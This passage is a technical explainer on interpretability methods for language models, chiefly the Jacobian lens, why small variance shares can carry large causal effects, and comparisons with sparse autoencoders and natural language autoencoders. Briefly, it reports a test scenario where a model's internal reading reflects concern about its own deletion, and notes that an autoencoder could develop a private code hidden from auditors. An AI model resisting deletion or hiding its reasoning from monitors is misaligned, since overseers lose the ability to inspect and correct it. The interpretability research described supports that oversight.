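The difference could still be real. One reason is that the model may represent a written word's spelling, grammatical form and place in the sentence as well as its meaning. A concept the model infers has no written form, so its vector should contain less of this extra information, and lens vectors would make up a larger share of the vector.

An experiment on imagined properties supports this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues tested four properties of text: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalization. For each, they computed a vector from real examples with and without the property, then removed the vector's J-space component. They measured how far the model's activations moved along the remainder when the text had the property, and when the text lacked it but the model followed an instruction to imagine it, such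 as "Imagine that the following code is written in Python".

Text that had the property moved the activations by three to six standard deviations. The instruction to imagine the property moved them by at most about one, although it usually raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations. So the text changed a part of the activations that imagining barely changed. If words for concepts work the same way, naming a concept would add something to the activations that the lens can't describe. But the experiment tested properties of a text, with 24 examples of each, and didn't measure what share of the activations was explained.

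The model may also write a concept into the J-space more strongly when it needs the concept for another step. A two-step question requires the model to identify China and then use it to find something else, while "Tell me about China" only requires it to talk about China.

Gurnee and colleagues showed a model 11 passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model only had to continue the passage, it broke the lines in the right places, but numbers almost never appeared among the top three words in the J-lens. When they asked it how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at many positions. Numbers appeared at even more positions when they asked what letter that number starts with, though the model never wrote the number itself.

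This suggests that using a number silently can bring it into the J-space more often than reporting it does. The evidence is indirect, because a word can rank among the top three without accounting for much of the activation. The letter question is also worded differently from the counting question, which could affect the readout.

A third possibility is that a prompted concept is broader than a silent intermediate. Before answering "Tell me about elephants", the model may represent many facts about their size, habitat, behavior and conservation, and 16 lens vectors may be too few to cover them. For a two-step question, the model may need little more than the animal's identity. If so, the share explained should keep rising for prompted concepts as lens vectors are added, but level off sooner for intermediates.

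This comparison may understate how far prompted concepts fall behind silent intermediates. The prompted vector comes from just before the reply, when the model is about to write about the concept and may be about to write its name. In the late layers, the J-lens is especially good at reading words the model is about to write, which should raise the share explained for prompted concepts.

### An experiment that would decide

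A fair comparison would use the same concepts and questions for both kinds of vector and change only whether the prompt names the concept. For example:

- **Named:** "The capital of China is"
- **Implied:** "The capital of the country with the Great Wall is"

Both prompts end with the same word and have the same answer. For each concept, researchers would write perhaps 20 such pairs with different questions and cues, and keep those the model answers correctly. They would record the activation at the final token and average it separately for the named and implied prompts. From each average, they would subtract the mean over the same set of other concepts. The concepts should come from several categories, so that countries don't dominate.

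At each layer, gradient pursuit would then describe both vectors with the same number of lens vectors, and the weights would be refit afterward. Repeating this with one to 50 lens vectors would test whether prompted concepts are broader. As a control, the search would run again with the whole set of lens vectors randomly rotated.

Researchers should also vary the number of prompts. If averaging explains the gap, the shares for both kinds of vector should rise with more prompts, and they should be about the same when both kinds are averaged over the same number. Comparing vectors computed from two halves of the prompts would show how much noise is left. Including the original "Tell me about China" prompt would let researchers compare the results with the published 6–7%.

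If the difference is real, a further condition could help show whether it arises because the concept is unwritten or because the model needs it for another step. For another method in the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word without using it, covering roughly 12,700 target words. At the end of such a passage, the concept is still unwritten, but the model is about to say it rather than use it for another step. If the vectors from these passages have as high an explained share as those for implied concepts, the missing written word is the likelier cause. If only the implied concepts have a high share, the need for another step is a better explanation. This comparison is informative only in the middle layers, because the lens reads any upcoming word well near the end of the network.

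The experiment would take little compute, since 100 concepts with 20 pairs of prompts each require only 4,000 short runs of a model. If the difference between named and implied shares varied across concepts with a standard deviation of 4 points, 100 concepts would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.8 points. Researchers could also use published lenses instead of computing their own. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest being Llama 70B, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lens files for Qwen3.6-27B. Because the widths and vocabularies of these models are public, researchers could check the random control against the chance formula, which isn't possible for Claude.

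## Why can a small share of the variance carry most of the effect?

Explained variance measures a component's length, while an intervention measures how strongly the later layers respond when a researcher changes that component. These can differ greatly because a network may amplify one direction and barely respond to another. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space component accounted for most of a concept's measurable influence on reports and silent reasoning, though it made up only about a fifteenth to a seventh of the concept's vector. The evidence is weaker for reports than for reasoning, because the design of the report test and the definition of the lens vectors both favor this result.

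### How a swap works

The main test exchanges one concept for another inside the network and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Suppose the activation is (5.6, 0.8, 7), the lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the lens vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The swap has four steps:

1. Find the weights on the two lens vectors that best rebuild the activation. Here they are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", which together give (5.6, 0.8, 0).
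2. Exchange the weights. One "spider" and five "ant" give (4, 4, 0).
3. Add back the part that the two vectors did not cover, (0, 0, 7). The new activation is (4, 4, 7).
4. Let the remaining layers run, and see whether the answer changes.

Plain inner products would not work in the first step, because the two lens vectors overlap. The activation's inner product with "ant" is 4, but 3 of those 4 units come from "spider". If the matrix $V$ holds the two vectors as columns and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, the weights are $c = V^\dagger h$, and the new activation is

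$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two weights. Gurnee and colleagues make this change at every token position. To compare the parts of a concept vector, they repeat the swap with the J-space components of the two concepts in place of the lens vectors, and then with the two remainders.

In the test of prompted concepts, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. A swap replaced the model's item with another, for example soccer with rugby. The new item was never among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap, and the swap succeeded if the new item reached the top five. The test of silent intermediates used 90 two-step questions, and a swap succeeded if the model gave the answer that fits the new intermediate. If a question depends on China and the swap replaces it with France, the model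 should give the answer for France.

| Exchanged part | Prompted concept reaches the top five | Answer follows the new intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | No effect | 6% |

With 90 questions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the larger figures in the last column. The difference between the lens vectors and the J-space component is within that margin, but the gap between them and the remainder is too large to be due to chance.

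The best swaps of intermediates still failed on about 40% of questions, so these percentages only compare the parts with each other and don't fully explain how the model reaches its answers. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them. The swap produced the right new answer on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap.

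A second test adds a concept instead of exchanging it. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, injected a vector while it read the user's message, and asked what it noticed. With each vector injected at its best strength, the model reported the concept correctly nearly as often for the J-space component as for the pure lens vector, but rarely for the remainder.

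### Holding the lens coordinates fixed

The remainder's small effect could still depend on lens vectors. Changing the remainder might lead a later layer to work out the new concept and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. To block this route, Gurnee and colleagues held the concept's lens coordinates fixed:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the activation's coordinates along the concept's lens vectors, at every layer and position.
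2. Run it again, this time swapping the remainder.
3. At each layer, reset those coordinates to their recorded values and leave everything else as it is.
4. See whether the answer still changes.

The swap's success rate on two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%, so at least three quarters of the remainder's effect depended on a change in the lens coordinates. If the remainder affected the answer independently of those coordinates, the swap would still have worked. The effect disappeared for prompted concepts and nearly disappeared in the injection test.

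However, the control is biased, because resetting the lens coordinates to their original values preserves the old concept as well as blocking the new one. When the remainders of China and France are exchanged, the coordinates still indicate China at full strength. The drop to 6% shows that the remainder can rarely override an intact signal in the J-space. The remainder might have more effect if that signal were missing, which could be tested by setting the coordinates to their average over many concepts instead.

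### Did the equal sizes decide the result?

In both tests on prompted concepts, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length, which enlarged the J-space component by a factor of 3.6 to 4 relative to the remainder.

This is a fair way to measure effect per unit of length, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size. The remainder's natural length is about 3.8 times that of the J-space component, so the J-space component must be at least that many times as effective per unit of length to contribute more.

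The success rates of 59% and 5% seem to clear that bar easily, since one is twelve times the other. But a success rate is not proportional to the strength of an effect. Suppose a swap succeeds when its push toward the new word exceeds a threshold, and that the thresholds vary from trial to trial around an average of 1. The pushes needed to produce 59% and 5% then depend on how widely the thresholds vary:

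| Standard deviation of the thresholds | Push at equal size: J-space component, remainder | Push at natural size: J-space component, remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05, 0.67 | 0.27, 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.11, 0.18 | 0.28, 0.17 |

In the first case, the J-space component is only 1.6 times as effective as the remainder per unit of length, so the remainder has the larger effect at natural size. In the second case, the J-space component is 6.3 times as effective per unit of length, so it has the larger effect even at a quarter of the remainder's length. Both cases give exactly the published success rates, so those rates alone are not enough to resolve the objection.

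The injection test gives better evidence on this point. Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each part and compared the best results. The remainder produced few reports even at strengths several times larger than the J-space component needed, so restoring its natural advantage in length doesn't make it effective. Because they compared the best results, an unlucky choice of strength doesn't explain the failure either.

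They also removed lens vectors from activations, which involves no rescaling. At each token position, they set the activation's projection onto each of the ten most active lens vectors to zero, except for vectors corresponding to words the model was already about to produce. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but barely changed performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. The J-space at its natural size is therefore necessary for this kind of reasoning. The experiment can't show that the J-space contributes more than the rest of the activation, because removing the rest, which is most of the activation, would probably break the model.

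The main text of the paper doesn't mention rescaling for the swaps of silent intermediates. The swap formula doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, because doubling both vectors halves the weights and leaves the change to the activation the same. The size of the change depends on what the activation already contains. Without rescaling, swapping the remainder would normally move the activation two to three times as far as swapping the J-space component, since the remainder of an intermediate's vector is that much longer. The J-space component's success rate of 61%, against 28% for the remainder, would then favor the J-space component even though swapping it makes a smaller change. If the researchers did equalize the sizes, the same objection applies as for prompted concepts. Publishing each part's success rate at several sizes would settle the matter for both tests.

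### Why later layers respond more to some directions

A small component can have a large effect if later layers amplify it. Gurnee and colleagues measured this amplification in the MLP blocks. They fed a direction of length 1 into the next layer's block, measured the length of the output, and divided it by the median for random directions. They call this ratio the MLP gain.

The median gain of lens vectors is close to 1 in the early layers, rises to about 10 in the workspace layers, and falls again near the end. The median gain of the directions that individual MLP neurons write stays close to 1 throughout. Similarly, the SAE features most closely aligned with a few words have the highest gain, while the least aligned half stays near the level of random directions.

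In a concept vector of length 1, a J-space component that explains 6.5% of the variance has a length of 0.255, and the remainder has a length of 0.967. If a block amplifies the component by a factor of 10 and leaves the remainder's length unchanged, the component's output is longer than the remainder's, at 2.55 compared with 0.97. If those outputs are at right angles, the component accounts for 87% of the output's squared length, up from 6.5% of the input's.

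This calculation assumes the block handles each part separately, which a real MLP doesn't do. Gurnee and colleagues note that the gain may depend on whatever else the activation contains. They measured it for single lens vectors, not for sums of 16 or 25 of them. A block could also produce a long output in response to a direction without affecting the answer to the question at hand.

Attention heads, the parallel units that move information between token positions, provide a second form of amplification by copying content to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that pass on lens vectors most strongly and with the least distortion. Disabling these heads reduced the model's rate of reporting an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't lower it. In ordinary text, disabling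 the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. A concept that these heads copy to many positions can influence a later answer even if it makes up little of any one activation.

### What averaging Jacobians selects

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* explains why a large effect needs no particular share of the variance. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of its average effect on the final vector is a product of three factors:

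$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The factor $a(v)$ is the average size of the response to a change along $v$. The other two factors range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the response remains after averaging. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the response is similar at all later token positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it is similar in different texts. The product doesn't include how much the activations vary along $v$. A direction selected this way may therefore explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, as the paper proves with a two-dimensional counterexample.

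It is easy to construct an example of this kind. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with means of zero and variances of 99 and 1. In every context, the later layers multiply the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 10. The averaged Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the direction with the largest average effect is (0, 1). It explains 1% of the variance of the activations. In the output, however, the first entry has a variance of $0.1^2 \times 99$, or about 1, and the second has a variance of $10^2 \times 1$, or 100. The direction with 1% of the variance at this layer therefore produces 99% of the variance in the output.

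If we swap the two variances and leave the later layers alone, the Jacobian doesn't change. It still selects (0, 1), but that direction now explains 99% of the variance. Someone who saw only the Jacobian could not tell the two cases apart.

Averaging can also hide a direction that matters. If the later layers multiply the first entry by 10 in half of all contexts and by −10 in the other half, the effects cancel in the average and the lens misses that entry. The remainder of a concept vector may contain directions whose effects depend on context in this way. Researchers can't rule this out by looking at the lens, so they have to swap the remainder and measure the effect.

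Tests on four open models support the theory. The leading directions of the averaged Jacobian had larger and more consistent effects on held-out text than random directions did. But the directions in which activations vary most also had surprisingly large effects. In Qwen3-14B, after the first five directions, their effects were as large as those of the Jacobian's directions. So a direction can have a large effect without having low variance, and the theory allows but doesn't predict the small share of variance that lens vectors explain in Claude's activations.

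### Where concept directions lie in the variance spectrum

Two studies seem at first to conflict on whether concept vectors point along directions of high or low variance. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, computed vectors for 27 concepts in 17 open models, using the final-layer activations for pairs of words such as a country and its capital. They found that the vectors pointed mostly along low-variance directions. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed theirs from pairs of stories, for example one about compassion and a matching one about cruelty. In Qwen3-8B, activations varied more along these vectors than along random directions.

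Scherbakov and colleagues measured how much activations vary from token to token, while Acharya and colleagues measured how much the rows of the unembedding matrix vary. Acharya's team ranked directions from strongest to weakest and counted how many they needed, starting with the strongest, to capture half of a vector's squared length. On average, those directions held 76% of the matrix's total variance for random vectors and 93% for concept vectors. The difference was clear in 14 of the 17 models, all except two small Llama models and OLMoE.

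A direction can be weak in one of these rankings and strong in the other. If the rows of the unembedding matrix differ mainly in their first entry and activations vary mainly in their second, the direction (0, 1) is at the bottom of the unembedding ranking and the top of the activation ranking. Both studies included a version of Qwen3-8B, where Acharya and colleagues found concept vectors at the far end of the tail. The two results therefore probably describe different properties of the same kind of model. Acharya and colleagues warn that the variance of activations may show a different structure. The studies also used different concepts and layers, so nobody has yet compared the two rankings for a single set of vectors.

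The unembedding result helps to explain why lens vectors capture so little of a concept vector. If $w_q$ is the row for token $q$, the variance that Acharya and colleagues assign to a direction $v$ of length 1 is essentially

$$\operatorname{mean}_q\,(w_q\cdot v)^2,$$

the average squared change in the token scores when the final vector moves one unit along $v$. A concept vector in the tail thus points mostly where movement has little direct effect on the average word's score. Lens vectors, which researchers define by their effect on words, would naturally miss most of it. There is a loophole, because a direction that strongly raises the score of one word out of 150,000 barely changes this average. The result also applies to the last layer, while Claude's workspace ends before it.

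Scherbakov and colleagues also measured how MLP blocks respond to a push along a direction, but their "gain", unlike the one for Claude, counts only the part of the response along that direction. It is negative when the block opposes the push. At the tenth block of Qwen3-8B, it was −0.34 for random directions, −0.19 for concept vectors and about −0.08 for the directions of greatest variance. The blocks thus cancel less of a push along a concept vector than along a random direction, and they cancel less as the activations vary more along the direction.

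The two kinds of gain are not interchangeable. A block that reads "spider" and writes "eight" has a large gain by the measure used for Claude, which counts output in any direction, but zero gain by Scherbakov and colleagues' measure if the two words have perpendicular directions. High variance may help a concept survive from layer to layer, while a strong response in other directions lets the network use the concept for the next step.

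### Changes that ordinary text never causes

The activations that text produces lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension than the full space. At any point on this surface, tangent directions run along it and normal directions lead straight off it. For example, on a circle around the origin, a small step from (1, 0) in the direction (0, 1) stays close to the circle, while an equally small step in the direction (1, 0) moves directly away from it.

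A Jacobian gives the network's response to every possible small change in its activations, including changes that no text would cause. A small share of the variance paired with a large effect could therefore be misleading. If activations never move along some direction, that direction explains none of the variance, but pushing the activations along it may still have a strong effect. We would then learn something about the intervention but nothing about how the network normally works.

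Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, separated tangent and normal directions in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They projected each activation onto the tangent directions at that point and read the result with an ordinary J-lens. On most of their tasks, the expected word ranked at least as high as it did with the full activation, so most of what the lens can read lies in the tangent part. On arithmetic, however, the normal part alone gave better readouts than the full activation in OLMo-2 7B, and both projections made the readouts worse in Llama-3.2 3B.

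Mackey and colleagues then built a new lens from only the tangent part of each Jacobian. It worked much worse, though they had expected it to work better, and a lens built from the normal part kept more of the signal. They traced this to averaging the Jacobians. Individual Jacobians respond strongly to tangent changes, but these responses point in different directions from one activation to the next, so averaging increasingly cancels them in the later layers. The responses to normal changes are more consistent, so they survive the averaging.

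Much of the lens vectors' content therefore comes from how the network responds to changes that don't occur at the activation in question. The vectors can still be relevant to ordinary processing, because a direction that is perpendicular to the surface at one point can be tangent to it at another. On the circle, the direction (1, 0) is perpendicular at the point (1, 0) but tangent at (0, 1), and the activations as a whole vary as much in that direction as in any other.

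The network's normal behavior doesn't fully determine its lens vectors. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, two smooth functions can agree on every activation that text produces and still have different averaged Jacobians. They also show in a small demonstration that training can change what the lens displays while leaving a model's outputs almost the same. Pushing activations along a lens vector therefore gives better evidence when the size of the push stays within the range that real text produces. Removing lens vectors that are already active stays closer to that range than injecting a new one at high strength.

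### Is the result true by definition?

A lens vector is by definition a direction that raises a word's score, so the finding that lens vectors influence what a model says could be circular. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some connection between the lens and the model's reports follows from how the lens is built.

For prompted concepts, the objection goes further than that. A small change $\delta$ to an activation changes the score of token $q$, to a first approximation and on average over contexts, by $v_q\cdot\delta$, where $v_q$ is the token's lens vector. An exact fit leaves the remainder at right angles to the lens vectors it uses. If the reconstruction of the "rugby" vector includes the lens vector for "Rugby", adding the remainder therefore changes the average score of "Rugby" by

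$$v_{\text{Rugby}}\cdot(x-\hat{x}) = 0.$$

A test of whether the remainder makes the model say "Rugby" is likely to fail because of how the researchers constructed the remainder. The 5% success rate is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, though it is still informative because the effect in a particular context can differ from the average and large changes don't follow the first-order approximation.

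Intermediate concepts are a better test because the model uses them without saying them. The lens vector for "ant" reflects how an activation makes the model say "ant", and its definition doesn't involve the number 6. Yet swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". When they exchanged the lens vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

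Changing a number that the model never writes can also change its answer. In one trial of the line-width experiment, the model correctly gave "F" as the first letter of a character count in the forties. After the researchers replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, it answered "S".

Gurnee and colleagues made swaps at different depths to check whether swapping the "spider" vector changes the answer only because that vector contains a little of the "8" vector. If so, swapping intermediates and swapping answers should take effect at the same depth. Swapping intermediates took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the later layers use the intermediate to compute the answer.

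The definition doesn't require the remainder of an intermediate's vector to be at right angles to the answer's lens vector. When the fit for France includes only country words, the remainder can still affect the score of "Paris" or "euro". This may be one reason the remainder succeeds on 28% of trials instead of 5%. It also makes the advantage of the J-space component harder to dismiss as a product of the definition.

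Comparing lenses suggests that a direction's influence doesn't depend only on how close it is to the output. If it did, the lens that best predicts the model's next word should also have the most influential directions. The tuned lens predicts the next word best at every depth, and the J-lens predicts it worst. Yet on two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate answer changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the tuned-lens or logit-lens direction.

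The definition also doesn't guarantee an effect on every task. For each of eight passages, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model called the Spanish passage French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about as often in that task as in the others, so the model must have relied on information about the language that the swap didn't change.

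## Do other ways of rebuilding activations explain more?

Methods that learn to reconstruct activations often explain well over half of the variance, while lens vectors explain at most 10% more than random directions do. Much of this gap arises because the learned methods adjust their directions, or even whole language models, to minimize reconstruction error, whereas a lens vector reflects a word's average effect on the output and isn't defined to match activations. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better description, though, because text containing false statements can still reconstruct an activation well.

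### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs learn to reduce squared error while using only a few features at a time, and newer designs differ in how they limit that number. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest weights and discards the others. A JumpReLU SAE discards weights below a learned threshold, and its training penalty counts active features regardless of their weights. Neither design penalizes large weights, so both show less shrinkage than standard SAEs.

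A 2024 study of GPT-4's activations, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million features. It found that the error falls with training compute roughly as

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $L$ is one minus the centered explained variance and $C$ is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training took. An SAE with a hundred-thousandth of that compute would explain about 76% of the variance. If the trend continued far beyond the SAEs in the study, one with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would explain 85%. The constant term puts the limit at 91%, however large the SAE becomes.

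### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of activations that SAEs leave out. It tested published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. They explain about 81% of the squared length if their length is the best fit for their direction, and more if they are too short.

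For each SAE, Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error in two:

$$x - \text{SAE}(x) = Bx + e(x).$$

They call $Bx$ the linear error and $e(x)$ the nonlinear error. The fit also includes a constant, which the formula omits. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000.

Suppose an SAE has no feature for the second entry of an activation. The error in that entry is always the entry itself, so a matrix that copies the entry predicts the error perfectly. Now suppose the SAE has the feature but ignores values below 1 and reproduces larger values exactly. As the entry grows, the error rises to 1 and then drops to zero. No straight line fits this pattern, so part of the error is nonlinear.

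About half of the error vector was linearly predictable, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for SAEs with more features. The error's squared length was even more predictable, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70–95% of its variation, and more than 90% in many cases. In most layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity or the activation's length did much worse.

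Shrinkage, where the SAEs make their reconstructions too short, can't account for most of the predicted error. It would make the error easy to predict, but the error would then point along the activation, and the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation.

The split matters most for predicting what larger SAEs can achieve. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, adding features while keeping the number active at once fixed reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. If this continues, adding features will never remove the nonlinear error, and the fitted trend suggests that some linear error will also remain. In the other layers Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error fell slightly as the SAEs grew, but they had fewer SAEs to compare there.

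Larger SAEs also reconstructed poorly the same tokens that smaller ones did. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. Researchers can therefore predict where a large SAE will do badly before they train it.

One explanation for the constant part is that it isn't a sum of features that an SAE could learn. To test this, Engels and colleagues took one SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and trained a new SAE on the linear part of its error and another on the nonlinear part. The original SAE had about 16,000 features, with around 60 active at a time, and the two parts of its error were about the same size. The new SAEs left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained. Features learned from the linear error also scored about 5 points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences fit the explanation, but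 they are small, and the nonlinear error may still contain some ordinary features.

Engels and colleagues kept the SAEs' directions but chose better weights by gradient pursuit, the search that Gurnee and colleagues use for lens vectors. This lowered the unexplained share by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network were more useful. They predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so some of what one SAE misses can be recovered from information elsewhere in the network.

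### Directions for whole words and phrases

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, and adding vectors for longer expressions could raise the share it explains. Gurnee and colleagues developed two extensions. Their template lens uses the passages mentioned earlier, which lead up to a word without using it. For each word $w$, they average the activations at the ends of its passages to get $\mu_w$, subtract the mean over all words, and multiply by the inverse covariance matrix:

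$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, and the average activation before "photosynthesis" differs from the overall mean by (10, 1). Without $\lambda I$, the template is (0.1, 1). A difference of 10 in the first entry is as unusual as a difference of 1 in the second, so the template gives them equal influence on the word's score.

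The method resembles the J-lens more than it seems to. If activations followed a normal distribution, a result called Stein's lemma would give

$$\operatorname{mean}\big(\nabla g(x)\big) = \Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{mean}\big(g(x)(x-\mu)\big)$$

for any smooth function $g$. Let $g$ be the probability that the model continues with $w$. The left side is then the average effect of the activation on saying the word, which is close to what the J-lens measures, and the right side is proportional to the template. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the match is only approximate.

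On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens found single-token intermediate words well but did much worse as the words got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length. For example, the J-lens showed only the fragment "phot" where the template lens showed "photosynthesis". Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens did not have this effect.

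The template lens also has some of the tuned lens's weaknesses. It sometimes shows the answer too early instead of the intermediate step, and a few words keep appearing where they make no sense. Someone also has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and nobody can list every phrase a model might represent. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides a version for Qwen3.6-27B with more than 13,000 entries, including phrases such as "ice cream" and "what this means".

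The oracle lens removes the need for a list. It uses two additional trained models: a reconstructor, which learns from the template lens to turn any phrase into a vector, and an oracle, which proposes phrases for a given activation. Reading an activation takes three steps:

1. The oracle proposes phrases, typically ten phrases of four tokens each.
2. The reconstructor turns each phrase into a vector.
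3. Nonnegative least squares finds the best weights for these vectors.

Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle for proposing phrases that give a good reconstruction, while the reconstructor stays fixed. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance at tokens in the assistant's turns of held-out conversations.

The 31% is about three times the 10% ceiling for lens vectors, but the two figures measure different things. Whitening gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones, the 31% includes whatever chance would explain, and the lens-vector figure comes from a different model.

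The oracle also has far more candidates to choose from. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about $5\times10^{20}$ four-token strings. If each had its own random direction in a space of 5,120 dimensions, the chance formula from earlier would give about 19% for the best ten. That figure greatly overstates what the oracle could gain by chance, because most strings are gibberish, similar phrases have similar vectors, and the oracle can't try them all. A proper control would be to train a second oracle with a reconstructor that gives phrases meaningless vectors.

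The phrases can be more informative than single words. At most tokens they predict the upcoming text, but at periods, line breaks and similar places they often comment on the situation. In a test scenario where an AI system learns that a company plans to wipe it, one phrase at an email's timestamp was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". Gurnee and colleagues also sampled continuations from the model at the same point, and these contained nothing like it.

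### Rebuilding an activation from a written description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in prose and then rebuilds it from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) makes one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads the description and outputs a vector.

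Both copies are first trained on summaries of text passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, after which the NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the original activation more accurately, while the reconstructor continues to train. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60–80% of the variance in activations from two thirds of the way through each model. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, this second stage raised the score from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 GPUs. All these scores are calculated with the mean subtracted and every activation scaled to the same length, so that giant activations don't dominate.

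The score depends only on the vector, so the text can score well without being true. The reconstructor is a language model, and even a wrong detail can provide information it can use. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA produced text naming a source that the passage didn't mention. The name was wrong, but it still indicated that the topic was Korean history, which may be all the reconstruction required. Across many passages, deleting false claims related to the passage hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones.

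The verbalizer made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same during training while the explained variance rose. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several neighboring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text but not claims about what the model was thinking, which are usually the ones an auditor cares about.

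An NLA could also develop a private code that only its reconstructor can decode. In some early runs without the preparation stage, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the explained variance increased. The finished NLAs show little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or reordering their points lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

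A much higher score doesn't always make a method more useful. Gurnee and colleagues had an automated investigator judge 18 claims about a model's thinking in six conversations. In four of them, the investigator did about as well with only the top 25 J-lens words at each token it chose to examine as it did with an NLA. In the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10 with the J-lens words, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the NLA. Those two required more precise statements than a list of words provided, such as whether the model already took the user for a Russian speaker before any obvious clue. The correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, so the test probably favored the NLA.

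### Alternatives that don't train a dictionary

Liu and Han (*ICA Lens*, 2026) find directions without training an SAE by using independent component analysis, a statistical method from the 1990s. They scale the activations to equal length, subtract the mean, whiten the result, and rotate the axes until the values along each one are as far as possible from a normal distribution. They expect values along a meaningful direction to be near zero on most tokens and large on a few, while values from a random mixture of many influences would be closer to normally distributed.

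Explained variance isn't informative for Liu and Han's method. The method finds at most one direction per dimension, and a full set can rebuild every scaled activation exactly, as any full set of independent directions can. Liu and Han instead tested how well a few directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B could identify properties such as a news article's topic. Their directions were competitive with published SAEs and consistently better than principal components. Principal components explain more variance than any other fixed set of the same size, so maximizing explained variance did not produce the directions that best identified these properties.

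Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do train a model of the activations, but it has no single set of directions for the whole space. It divides the space into regions, each with its own center $\mu_k$ and ten local directions, the columns of $W_k$. An activation is then approximately

$$x \approx \sum_k R_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k + W_k z_k\big),$$

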